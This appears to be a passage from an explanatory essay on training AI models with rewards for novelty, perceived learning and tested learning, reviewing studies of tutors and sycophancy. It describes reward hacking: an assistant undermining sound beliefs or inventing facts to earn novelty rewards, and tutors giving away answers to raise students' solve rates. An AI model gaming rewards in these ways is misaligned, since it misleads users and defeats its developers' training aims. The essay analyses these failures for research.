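Training on reported novelty would have rewarded the AI that promoted conspiracy theories. Training on belief change would not have clearly favoured either version, because the average shifts were about the same size, although arguing against a theory produced more of the very large ones. Asking participants whether the AI was misleading might not have helped, since they rated the two versions about equally unbiased. They also found the AI that argued for the theory more collaborative, so their reports of novelty may partly reflect how much they liked the conversation. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced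 similar results.

News on social media shows a similar link between novelty and falsehood. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 chains of Twitter posts from 2006 to 2017, each spreading a story that fact-checking organizations had already judged. False stories were 70% more likely to be shared than true ones, even after the researchers controlled for differences between the accounts that posted them.

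Vosoughi and colleagues measured the novelty of each story's text by comparing its topics with those of tweets that users had seen in the previous 60 days. False stories were more novel on all three of their measures. Replies to false stories also expressed more surprise, which suggests that readers noticed the novelty. This fits the idea that false news spreads partly because it is new, but the researchers say they can't claim that novelty causes sharing. False stories also provoked more disgust, and the data cover only stories that fact-checkers chose to investigate.

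Rewarding an assistant for changing people's minds could make its claims less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found a disproportionate drop in accuracy among the most persuasive models it tested.

### How an assistant could game the reward

Trivia is the easiest way to tell someone something new. A fact about the history of houseplants would be new and true but do nothing for the business. Asking users whether the answer was useful would help discourage trivia. The developer could also use a scoring rule to score users' beliefs about a question that matters, such as whether each new subscriber will bring in more than they cost. The developer would have to choose the question, because an assistant could choose obscure ones on which almost any answer would improve the user's score.

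An assistant could also contradict whatever the user believes. If a user is rightly 90% sure of something and the assistant reduces this to 50%, it earns 0.51 nats for the belief change. Moving an undecided user to 90% earns only 0.37, so the assistant would earn more by undermining a sound belief than by creating one. It could then restore the original belief and earn another 0.37. If it were rewarded by the change in log score instead, it would lose 0.59 and then regain it, for no overall gain.

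Invented facts are an even easier source of novelty, because the assistant can make up any number of them and the user can't have heard them before. Under an entity count, an imaginary plant fair counts the same as a real one. Users may report both as new, and only someone who looks up the imaginary fair will find out that it doesn't exist.

### Where the check could come from

Mathematics has the simplest check, because a program can compare an answer with the known solution. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, gave a bonus to correct solutions that differed from a model's other attempts at the same problem. They represented each solution as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and calculated

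bonus = 1 − similarity to the closest other solution, if the answer is correct; otherwise 0

Hu and colleagues gave a small model a bonus for novel answers, but only when the answers were correct. The bonus raised the model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 47.1% to 51.1%. When the model had 16 attempts at each problem, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 66.4% to 70.6%. Hu and colleagues measured novelty against the model's own solutions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the answers would have been new to a user. But a developer could similarly reward an assistant for novelty only after its answer has passed a check.

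Researchers can check the accuracy of what a reader comes to believe by using factual questions with known answers. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, took questions from existing datasets and turned each into a request for a paragraph on the subject. A model wrote the paragraph, and a reader used it to estimate the probability of each possible answer to the original question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. The reward didn't need to include the reader's earlier belief, because that belief is the same whichever paragraph the reader sees and so doesn't change which paragraph scores higher.

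Band and colleagues first taught the model to express doubt, with phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". After training, its paragraphs led to forecasts that were about as accurate as those based on paragraphs from models trained for factual accuracy, but better calibrated. The improvement carried over to scientific questions and biographies that the model had not trained on. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a related reward that uses the model's own stated confidence. It gives credit for a correct answer and subtracts a penalty for misplaced confidence.

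Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, directly rewarded models when their own beliefs, not a user's, moved towards the truth. The models played Twenty Questions and earned a reward for each question whose answer raised the probability they gave to the secret word. The larger model found the word in 33.7% of games, compared with 24.4% under a similar method that rewarded only the final result. Training ignored falls in probability, which made it more stable, but an assistant trained this way on users' beliefs could earn rewards by confusing users and then correcting them.

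Most conversations have no secret word or answer key, but a developer could still have another model look up an answer's claims, as Costello and colleagues did to measure accuracy. They also told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for conspiracy theories, the share of clearly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell by roughly two-thirds. Its arguments against the theories remained about as effective.

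Even so, the truthful version raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points on average. Some of its claims were still false, but selected true facts can mislead too, as they did in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. The check should therefore also cover the conclusion the user is likely to draw. The checking model can be wrong as well, and if the lock-in hypothesis is right, it may have learned the same errors from users as the assistant did.

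For the plant seller, a program can check the arithmetic and a search can confirm that the fairs exist. But on questions like whether the seller should risk a secure job for a business they might love, a developer would have no correct answer to score the user's conclusion against.

No experiment seems to have trained a general assistant on users' reports of novelty and then measured its sycophancy, so it remains unknown whether rewarding novelty would reduce sycophancy in practice. Han and colleagues came closest, but they trained on heart reactions from users. A direct test would train separate copies of one model on satisfaction ratings, on reported novelty, and on reported novelty with a truth check. It would also have to count unjustified objections, which a test of sycophancy alone would miss.

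## Do users know when an answer has taught them something?

Users can find an answer new and still be unable to use it. A developer could therefore ask users whether they learned something, or whether the answer helped them think a problem through. The replies measure how much users think they learned, which may differ from what a test would show.

In a 2026 experiment, changing the question had only a slight effect on which answers people chose. The bigger difficulty is that people often misjudge how much they have learned. Physics students felt that they learned more from lectures that taught them less, and high-school students didn't notice that practising with a chatbot had lowered their exam scores. Users may report their learning more accurately if they first explain what they have understood, but the evidence comes from one study of 85 people.

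### Asking whether an answer helped people think

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues call a reply "oracular" if it supplies an interpretation, a decision or a finished message. Telling the plant seller to keep the job would be oracular. A non-oracular reply could help the seller decide by comparing the $60 cost of winning a subscriber with the $40 that each subscriber brings in, then asking how much money the seller could afford to lose.

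The researchers trained four open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, to give fewer oracular replies:

1. They gathered 6,821 prompts to which an assistant had given an oracular reply. Some came from WildChat, and others from the three-week trial of sycophantic and challenging assistants.
2. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a less oracular reply to each prompt.
3. They trained the models with DPO, always marking the new reply as the better one.

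This training didn't use users' opinions. The researchers then scored the models' replies with ArmoRM, an existing reward model. Scores fell most for the models that had moved furthest from oracular replies. These models asked more clarifying questions, which are less helpful in the moment. Further training on a reward model like ArmoRM would probably push them back towards deciding for users.

People's choices depended on how they were asked to choose. The researchers showed 198 people ten prompts each, with one reply from an original model and one from its retrained version. One randomly chosen group was asked which reply they preferred, and picked the retrained model's 46% of the time. The other group was asked to choose as if they wanted to think the situation through and interpret it for themselves, and picked the retrained model's reply 53% of the time.

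Training can magnify a difference as small as seven points. The Bradley-Terry formula turns 46% into a score gap of −0.16 and 53% into one of +0.12. Suppose a model starts out writing both kinds of reply equally often, and all replies of the same kind have the same score. With β at 0.1, which lets the model move far from its starting behavior, it would write non-oracular replies 17% of the time after training on the first question and 77% of the time after training on the second.

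The experiment is still weak support for using the second question. The 53% is barely distinguishable from an even split, and the statistical test appears to treat each person's ten choices as independent, which would overstate the certainty of the result. People were also judging replies to someone else's problem. Nobody tested their reasoning afterwards, so they may have chosen replies that only looked thoughtful.

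Many users seem to want help with their own thinking. In another part of the project, 52 people donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories and saw an analysis of them. Afterwards, 22 leaned towards an assistant that helps them reach their own conclusions, only 6 leaned towards one that tells them what to do, and 24 wanted an equal balance of the two.

But the same people had misjudged how they used their assistants. Before seeing the analysis, they ranked eight kinds of request by how often they made them. As a group, they ranked asking the assistant to decide for them fourth, but it was the most common kind in their messages. Gathering information for their own judgements, which they ranked second, came second to last. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their own most common kind of request. Someone who believes an assistant mostly helps them think might say so even when it is making their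 decisions.

### Classes that felt better and taught less

Researchers who study teaching can directly compare what people say they have learned with what they have actually learned. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues randomly split students in a Harvard physics course into two groups. One group had a lecture while the other had active learning, in which students work on problems during class, and the groups swapped for the next topic. At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture" and then took a multiple-choice test (described in the researchers' TheScienceBreaker article, *Are students learning as much as they think they are*).

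Students scored higher after active learning than after lectures, but felt they had learned less. They also rated the teaching in the lectures more highly. Deslauriers told The Harvard Gazette that actual learning and the feeling of learning were "strongly anticorrelated". The researchers got the same results when they repeated the experiment the following semester, according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, which puts the number of students at almost 150. Every student had both kinds of class, so the gap can't come from one group giving more generous ratings. Rewarding an assistant for the feeling of learning would therefore train it to lecture, even though these students learned more from active learning.

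Learners don't always give higher ratings to the teaching method that taught them less. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they had learned more from active sessions than from lectures. They already had degrees and a year of medical school, and the researchers suggest that advanced students may be better at judging their own learning. In *Using an ACTIVE teaching format versus a standard lecture format*, hospital residents scored 11 percentage points higher after active teaching but perceived no difference in how much they had gained. Only four or five people took the test after some of the lectures, so that comparison is shaky.

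Reports of this kind can also show a benefit that satisfaction ratings miss. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, compared two versions of a statistics workshop. In one, students took part in an experiment and analysed their own data. In the other, they heard about the experiment and analysed ready-made data. Among the 39 students who completed the evaluation, the hands-on version was associated with higher knowledge and confidence, but not with higher satisfaction.

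Experience may correct some of the error. Deslauriers said that overall evaluations rose in every Harvard course his team had converted to active learning. But students' doubts can last a whole course. In the survey reported in *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. The survey shows only an association, and the courses may have differed in other ways.

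Someone who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar subject is usually in the position of the physics students, not the medical students. They rarely take a test afterwards that would show they were wrong.

### What students believed after using a chatbot

Students who learn with AI make similar mistakes. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, then students worked on practice problems and took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

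Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others also had a basic GPT-4 chatbot, similar to ChatGPT, or a GPT-4 tutor. Teachers gave the tutor correct solutions and lists of common mistakes, and its instructions were to give hints without revealing the answer. The chatbot groups' scores below are the textbook group's averages plus the researchers' estimates of each chatbot's effect.

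| Result | Textbooks and notes | Basic chatbot | Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score, with help | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam score, without help | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |
| How much students thought they had learned | – | No clear difference from textbooks | No clear difference from textbooks |
| How well students thought they had done in the exam | – | No clear difference from textbooks | Better than textbooks |

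The basic chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. Students often asked it for the answer, and the researchers think they used it as a crutch. Yet these students didn't believe they had learned less or done worse than students without it. Students who used the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than the textbook group, but the two groups scored about the same.

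Each student practised in only one of these ways and couldn't see how much they would have learned in another. To answer "How much did you learn?", they have to estimate the difference, or at least guess how much of a good practice session was their own work.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes the full survey. In one question, students said how many minutes of exam time they would give up to have AI help. Users of the basic chatbot offered over two minutes more than the textbook group, and users of the tutor offered 3.7 minutes more. These offers were reasonable, since the help had raised their scores during practice, but they measure how much students valued the help rather than how much they learned from it.

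The students' reports were more useful for comparing two assistants, though, which is the choice a developer usually faces. On average, users of the tutor rated their learning, their performance and the usefulness of the practice higher than users of the basic chatbot did, and they also did better in the exam. The gaps in the ratings were small, so this is only weak evidence that perceived learning can identify the better of two assistants.

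A smaller study, *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), gave a less encouraging result. It randomly assigned 85 students and recent graduates to one of four assistants. A standard assistant gave a full answer straight away. Of the other three, one asked users to explain the answer back, one offered counterarguments, and one guided them with hints. Participants spent a few minutes learning an academic concept and up to 15 minutes on a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher marked.

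People who used the standard assistant rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but averaged only 1.90 out of 3 on the question about it and 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle. Both scores were the lowest of the four groups. The score differences were statistically significant only for the puzzle, where people given guided hints scored more than one standard deviation higher than those with the standard assistant.

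Participants also rated how much they trusted their assistant and how good it was to use. Neither rating differed significantly between the four groups, so a developer could not have used either one to identify which assistant taught the most. With about 21 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference.

*Evaluating a Custom Chatbot in Undergraduate Medical Education* (Ng, Siu and colleagues, 2025) reports that twenty medical students rated a custom chatbot above conventional resources for clarity, quality and satisfaction. But they did not score significantly better with the chatbot, even though they could use it as they worked.

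### Why a fluent answer feels like learning

People seem to judge how much they have learned partly by how easily they followed the explanation. Deslauriers says in the abstract of the University of Bergen talk *Beyond the Lecture* that polished lectures are so easy to listen to that they can give students a "powerful illusion of learning". Students can mistake the ease created by the lecturer's skill for a sign of their own understanding.

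In the critical reply, the assistant might work through the sums behind the $20 loss. Each step is obvious once it is written down, so the plant seller may feel able to do the same next time. But the seller already had all the figures and knew how to subtract. The seller had not thought to compare a subscriber's value with the cost of winning one, and the assistant supplied that idea. The seller could agree with every line of the explanation and still miss a similar problem in the next plan.

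Beginners have a further difficulty, because they need some knowledge of a subject to notice what they don't understand. Deslauriers and colleagues cite earlier research showing that novices are poor judges of their own competence. Someone who has never heard of the cost of winning a customer can't tell whether an explanation of it left out something important, such as subscribers who cancel early.

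Effort can mislead people in the opposite direction, because students who work on a problem themselves get stuck and make mistakes, which may feel like failing to learn. A participant in Eleftheriou and colleagues' study said the standard assistant "simplifies things so it goes faster" and takes fewer brain cells.

These experiments are consistent with the explanation but don't isolate the effect of fluency. Lectures and active classes differ in much more than fluency. In the study of 85 people, the standard assistant gave longer answers than the others, and its users didn't have the summaries and quizzes available to the other three groups. A better-controlled experiment would give people the same facts in smooth and awkward prose, then compare their ratings with their test scores.

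If fluency inflates perceived learning, a reward based on perceived learning would favour simple, confident explanations, including false ones. Suppose the second plant seller, whose boxes cost $16, doesn't notice that the assistant has used $26. A clear explanation of the imaginary $20 loss could feel as instructive to this seller as the true explanation does to the first. Both would report that they had learned something, so the assistant couldn't learn from their ratings which of them to warn.

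### Asking for an attempt before a rating

One possible improvement is the explain-back assistant in Eleftheriou and colleagues' study, which followed each explanation by asking users to say in their own words what they had understood, then corrected any mistakes. Its users gave the lowest rating of their own understanding of the concept among the four groups, 4.32 out of 5, but had the highest average mark, 2.36 out of 3.

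The researchers conclude that explaining the answer brought people's confidence closer to their real understanding. One participant described scrolling back up to check the answer. The researchers' conclusion is plausible, but a rating out of 5 and a mark out of 3 have no common scale, and the marks on this task didn't differ significantly between groups. Explaining the concept may have taught people more, as well as making them more cautious about how much they knew. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask some people to rate their understanding before explaining and others afterwards, then give everyone the same test.

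A developer could adapt the idea by asking the plant seller four questions in this order:

1. "Without looking back, can you explain why this plan would lose money?"
2. "Another business spends $45 to win each subscriber and earns $5 a month from each one for eight months. Would it make money, and how sure are you?"
3. "How well could you check the next plan without the assistant?"
4. "Did the answer help you reach your own view, or did it give you one?"

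The seller can discover a gap in their understanding while answering the first two questions, before giving a rating in the third. A seller who remembers only that advertising is expensive will struggle with the second question, which requires comparing $45 with $40, and might then give a lower, more accurate rating. The last question covers whether the answer helped the seller think, which may matter even if the seller learned no new method.

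No experiment seems to have trained an assistant on answers to questions like these. The first two also take several minutes, so a developer could ask them only occasionally. Looking for signs of thought in users' messages would be easier, but Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, found that such signs can mislead. They had 20 students learn about one topic with ChatGPT and another with Google, for up to ten minutes each. Students wrote richer messages to ChatGPT and showed more awareness of what they didn't know, but experts who graded their essays afterwards found no broad difference in quality.

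Perceived learning is also harder to turn into a reward than satisfaction is. A user can compare the tone of two replies side by side, but if the first reply teaches them a calculation, they can't learn it again from the second. A developer would therefore have to give different replies to similar users at random and compare the replies' average ratings. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people which reply they would prefer if they wanted to reason for themselves, but people then had to predict a benefit they hadn't yet experienced.

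An assistant could game these ratings too. If it comments on the seller's explanation, it can accept a vague one and congratulate the seller on understanding so quickly. If it chooses the practice problem, it can pick an easy one. If the developer rewards it for leaving judgements to users, it can avoid unwelcome facts by asking "How do you feel about your costs?" That question lets the seller decide but, like the warm reply, doesn't mention the $20 loss.

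A separate model could set the problem and mark the explanation, which would remove the first two opportunities. The developer would then have direct evidence of what the seller can do, and could reward the assistant for that instead of for the rating.

Nobody can grade the seller's choice between a steady income and their own business in the same way, because the right choice depends on what the seller values. For decisions like this, the user's report may be the best signal. The developer could still ask the seller to write down the main reasons for and against resigning before rating whether the assistant helped.

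## Can tested learning be turned into a reward?

A test measures what someone can do without the assistant, however much they think they have learned. Since 2025, researchers have trained AI tutors on test results, mostly in school mathematics. But language models played the students, and when their test scores were the only reward, the tutor learned to raise them by giving away answers. Researchers have since made the tests harder to exploit and the simulated students more realistic.

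Trials in 2026 found that students can learn from AI tutors, but nobody seems to have used real students' test scores to train a chatbot's replies. Tests also work only for questions with correct answers, so they can't settle whether the plant seller should resign.

### Rewarding a reply for the student's next answer

A developer can reward each reply for what the student does next. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, used a collection of conversations in which crowdworkers tutored a simulated student who had got a maths problem wrong. At each point in a conversation, the researchers followed these steps:

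1. They gathered four possible replies: the crowdworker's own, one from GPT-4o, and one from each of two smaller Llama models.
2. A student model, trained to predict how students respond in such conversations, estimated the chance that the student would answer correctly after each reply.
3. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 10 for teaching. It checked, for example, whether the reply was accurate, identified the mistake, offered a hint and withheld the final answer.
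4. The researchers rescaled the teaching score to run from 0 to 1 and combined the two measures.
5. If one reply's combined score beat another's by more than 0.1, the two became a training pair. The researchers then used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on about 9,700 pairs, after first teaching it to imitate GPT-4o's replies.

The combined score was

score = *λ* × chance of a correct answer + (1 − *λ*) × teaching score

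where *λ* is a weight between 0 and 1, normally 0.5.

In one problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen. The student has forgotten to subtract the cost of the strawberries. GPT-4o's reply worked out the $5 profit on half a dozen and asked for the total profit. The student model predicted a 59% chance that the student would then answer correctly. The trained tutor asked only for half of $50, and the predicted chance was 84%. Both replies got full marks for teaching, so their combined scores were about 0.80 and 0.92.

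In the test conversations, the predicted chance of a correct answer averaged 65% after the trained tutor's replies, 49% after GPT-4o's and 45% after the crowdworkers'. The trained tutor's teaching scores were almost the same as GPT-4o's. It raised the predicted chance of a correct answer mainly by setting smaller, more concrete tasks, which can be good teaching. But a tutor could also earn this reward by asking questions the student could already answer, and a student who can halve $50 may still forget the costs in the next problem.

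Two university students also ranked replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer. They favoured the trained tutor on average, but their rankings agreed only slightly more than would be expected by chance, and no real students used the tutor.

### Rewarding a whole lesson

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, waited until the end of the lesson to give a reward. This allowed them to reward an early question that only proved useful several turns later. The tutor was a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B played the student. They trained it on 10,000 maths problems that Llama could solve by itself, but on no more than 60% of attempts:

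1. The tutor and student discuss a problem for up to 16 turns. They have eight separate conversations about each problem.
2. After each conversation, the student attempts the problem several times. The share of correct attempts is the solve rate.
3. A judge model checks twice whether the tutor gave away the answer and twice whether it was helpful. The tutor passes only if all four verdicts are favourable.
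4. The researchers calculate the reward. If the tutor passes, the reward is the solve rate. If it fails, they subtract a fixed penalty.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the tutor's replies more likely if their conversation earned more than the average for that problem, and less likely if it earned less.

The reward can be written as

reward = solve rate − penalty × (0 if the tutor passes, 1 if it fails)

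The penalty exists because giving away the answer is the easiest way to raise the solve rate. Suppose one tutor states the answer and its student then solves the problem 90% of the time, while another guides its student, who succeeds 60% of the time. Without the penalty, the first tutor would earn the higher reward.

| Tutor | Solve rate | Judge's verdict | Reward with no penalty | Reward with a penalty of 0.5 |
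|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives away the answer | 90% | Fail | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Guides the student | 60% | Pass | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Any penalty above 0.3 makes guidance the better strategy here. But if guided students solved a harder problem only 30% of the time, a penalty of 0.5 would be too small, because giving away the answer would score 0.4 and guidance 0.3. The judge also has to catch the giveaways. If it caught only half of them on the original problem, the tutor that gives away answers would average 0.65 and again score higher than the one that guides.

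The experiment produced the same exploit. The table shows how much each tutor raised the student's solve rate on new problems, and how often a different judge model found that the tutor had given away the solution.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate, in percentage points | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
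| Penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With a low penalty, tutors also gave answers away in pieces, for example by reducing a problem to a sum such as 2 + 3. Larger penalties usually reduced leaks, but a penalty of 1.0 led to more leaks than 0.75 did.

The test was weak from the start because the student could pass by copying. It attempted the same problem it had just discussed, with the whole conversation still in view. The test therefore measures how useful the transcript is, and a person who had learned nothing could do equally well.

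### A test on a new problem

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, set a harder test. Their simulated student is tested on a variant of the problem with different numbers or a different story, which the tutor never sees. During the test, the student can read what it wrote in the lesson but not what the tutor wrote, much like someone who takes their own notes into an exam. The researchers compare the result with the student's score on the same variant without any lesson:

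learning gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A student who improves from 40% to 70% has made half of the possible improvement, so the gain is 0.5. If the score falls, the reward is the size of the fall as a negative number.

Since the tutor's words are hidden, stating the solution should no longer help much. But a tutor with 4 billion parameters, trained on this test alone, handed over the solution in 61% of conversations. The simulated student improved about as much as it did with a tutor that gave away fewer answers. Handing over solutions neither raised nor lowered the reward, so training didn't discourage it.

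Macina and colleagues therefore gave the tutor a fixed penalty whenever it handed over the solution or said anything incorrect, however much the student learned. With this penalty, the small tutor handed over the solution in 31% of conversations. The researchers trained each version only once, so the exact figures could change if they repeated the comparison.

Their largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, also changed how it taught. Requests for students to justify their reasoning rose from 9% of its teaching moves to 22%, although they weren't part of the reward. Supplying answers fell from 16% to 2%. But the tutor stopped asking students to work independently. Independent work helps students with later problems, and each training conversation covered only one. Rewarding a tutor for results on an immediate test can therefore discourage teaching that takes longer to work.

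### Can a language model stand in for a student?

A simulated student can take thousands of lessons a day and start each one with no memory of the last. This lets researchers try eight different lessons on the same student, which they could not do with a person. But a tutor trained this way learns what works on simulated students, which may not work on people.

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated replies with those of real middle-school students in online maths lessons. One simulator, GPT-4.1 with a prompt adapted from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, gave the same kind of reply as the real student, such as an answer or a request for information, only half the time. When the real student made a mistake, the simulator made the same one in just 2% of cases. Smaller models trained on real conversations matched the kind of reply about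 two-thirds of the time, but the best of them reproduced only 8% of the mistakes.

An exact match is a demanding standard, because even a real student might make a different mistake on another day. But the simulators that relied on prompts also gave correct answers too often, so a tutor could look effective because its simulated students were easy to teach.

Macina and colleagues used a small model as their simulated student and let it make its own mistakes instead of telling it to act confused. The mistakes are genuine, but they are a language model's, and the researchers acknowledge that the model lacks the limited working memory, feelings and developing misconceptions of human learners.

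In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to simulate learners in chess, English writing and mathematics, using records of real learners. They first trained one model for each subject on many people's records, so that it learned common mistakes and how answers change after guidance. They then made a separate copy for each of 60 people and trained it further on that person's records. Both stages were necessary because one learner leaves few records; half of the English learners had written three essays or fewer.

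The personal simulators predicted chess players' moves 52% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when it had a player's history in its prompt. The advantage in mathematics was much smaller. The simulators predicted the answer a student had chosen 64% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4.

The researchers also tested how readily the simulators accepted guidance. After a wrong chess move, the simulators switched to the recommended move 91% of the time, but this doesn't show that the real players would have. For chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the guidance, and the researchers counted success as reaching the correct answer. A simulator that always followed good advice would score 100%, though few people learn that easily. A tutor's reward also depends on predicting how someone will respond to a lesson, which is different from predicting their mistakes.

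To test the idea in training, the researchers rewarded a chess tutor when its guidance led a simulated player to a better move, as measured by the chess program Stockfish. Competitive players then rated the tutors' explanations.

| Chess tutor | Explanations with no misleading error | Quality of guidance, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 |
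| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 |

StudentSim produced the best-rated tutor, but its reward also checked whether the tutor described the board correctly and assessed its teaching style. The GPT-5.4 version had neither check. Some or all of the gain in accuracy could have come from the extra checks, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of a more realistic student. The researchers present it as a proof of concept, and they didn't measure whether anyone played better chess after using the tutor.

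*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave its simulated students an explicit record of which skills they had mastered, but rewarded the tutor for a judge model's scores rather than for students' test results. The scores covered eight qualities, including accuracy, adaptation to the student and emotional support. Training greatly improved the tutor's score for not leaking answers. This kind of reward depends on the judge model's standard for good teaching, so it shares some weaknesses with a rater's preferences.

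### What real students learned

In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies of AI tutoring. Of these, 77 evaluated the quality of teaching, but only 10 measured how much people learned. Just one tested whether learning lasted or transferred to new material. In many of the other studies, the researchers never claimed to measure learning, so leaving it out wasn't a failure. The reviewers conclude that AI tutors can teach, depending on how they are designed, how students use them and when learning is tested.

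The largest of the 2026 trials is *StudentBench*, by Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues. It included 2,383 people, mostly students aged 18 to 23, who took practice tests for the GRE, an exam for entry to graduate school. Some spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, some had a human tutor on a video call, and some watched unrelated videos. All then took a second test with different questions and no help. The AI tutors raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the videos did, or nearly two more correct answers out of 27. Their overall effect was statistically equivalent to that of human tutors.

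The tutors were general models with short instructions and had not been trained on these scores. The researchers hid the final questions from the tutors so that the tutors couldn't teach the answers. The trial had no group who practised alone, so some of the gain may have come from practice rather than conversation. It also didn't test anyone weeks later.

Some models whose lesson plans and practice problems experts rated poorly still produced learning gains as large as those from human tutors. When a method combines a test with a judge's opinion of the teaching, the judge may therefore reward qualities that make little difference to learning.

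*StudentBench* also indicates how noisy a learning reward would be. Individual gains varied with a standard deviation of about 16 points. If two assistants differed by 2 points in average gain, a developer would need roughly 1,000 people with each to detect the difference reliably. Because one person's test score is very weak evidence about a single reply, real scores are easier to use for choosing between finished assistants, or for improving simulated students, than as a direct reward for each conversation.

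Reinforcement learning has helped real students by choosing what they practise. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools, with results from 770 students. All had the same chatbot. Half worked through a fixed set of problems, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

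The algorithm estimated each student's starting level, speed of learning and likely ceiling, partly from their conversations with the chatbot. It then simulated possible sequences of problems and assigned the first problem in the most promising one. Students whose problems it chose scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI, enough to move an average student to about the 56th percentile. This is causal evidence that optimizing predicted learning can raise test scores. But the algorithm didn't train the chatbot's replies, so it couldn't make them less flattering.

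Other trials of AI tools had mixed results:

- *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised exams taken on paper. The uncertainty is large, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59.
- In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), secondary-school students in science who used a tutor called Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual. But 31% of students missed the final test, and more of them came from the comparison group.
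- In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), about 150 students in a course on mathematical proofs got AI help either earlier or later in the term. Earlier access made no detectable difference to their next exam without AI.
- *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial with 452 programming students in Munich. Those with a specially designed tutor or ChatGPT did better on a 90-minute exercise than those with neither, but they learned no more.

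In Bastani and colleagues' trial in Turkey, AI raised students' scores only while they could use it, so a reward based on the work they did with it would have favoured the AI.

### Would a tutor trained on tests flatter students less?

Nobody seems to have tested any of these trained tutors for sycophancy. Their training may reduce it somewhat, because a student will probably use a mistaken method in the test if the tutor agrees with it, and a wrong answer lowers the tutor's reward. Macina and colleagues also deter it directly, because confirming a student's error breaks the rule on correctness. But they don't report how often their tutors gave in when a student insisted on a wrong answer.

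Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues came closest to a check by testing whether tutors could find and correct mistakes in students' solutions. Training on solve rates with a penalty of 0.75 didn't help: the score for locating mistakes fell from 0.39 to 0.36, and the tutor corrected only 4% of mistakes both before and after training. The test also put no social pressure on the tutor, so a model that passes may still give in to a student who objects. A model can also fail the test because it is poor at mathematics.

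Assistants without this training sometimes give in to learners' misconceptions. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 as tutors. Simulated learners defended misconceptions by, for example, appealing to authority or to the tutor's sympathy, and the tutors gave way in 14.1% of their replies. The rate is uncertain because one of the two AI judges never found GPT-5.2 sycophantic and the other often did. According to *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), the test covers 360 groups of misconceptions in six subjects, from physics to economics. Running it on the same model before and after training on learners' test scores would show whether the new reward helps.

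Even a good test may not distinguish a true warning from a false one. The warning of a $20 loss is true for the first plant seller and false for the second, but it shows both the same calculation. If the test is about another business, both sellers may pass, and the assistant would earn the same reward for each warning.

A second question could be what each new subscriber is worth under the seller's own plan. A program can calculate the correct answer for each seller, so scoring this question would penalize the false warning. But an assistant that taught the arithmetic perfectly could still tell the seller that they were born to run a business without penalty, because no question covers that claim.

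### Beyond subjects with answer keys

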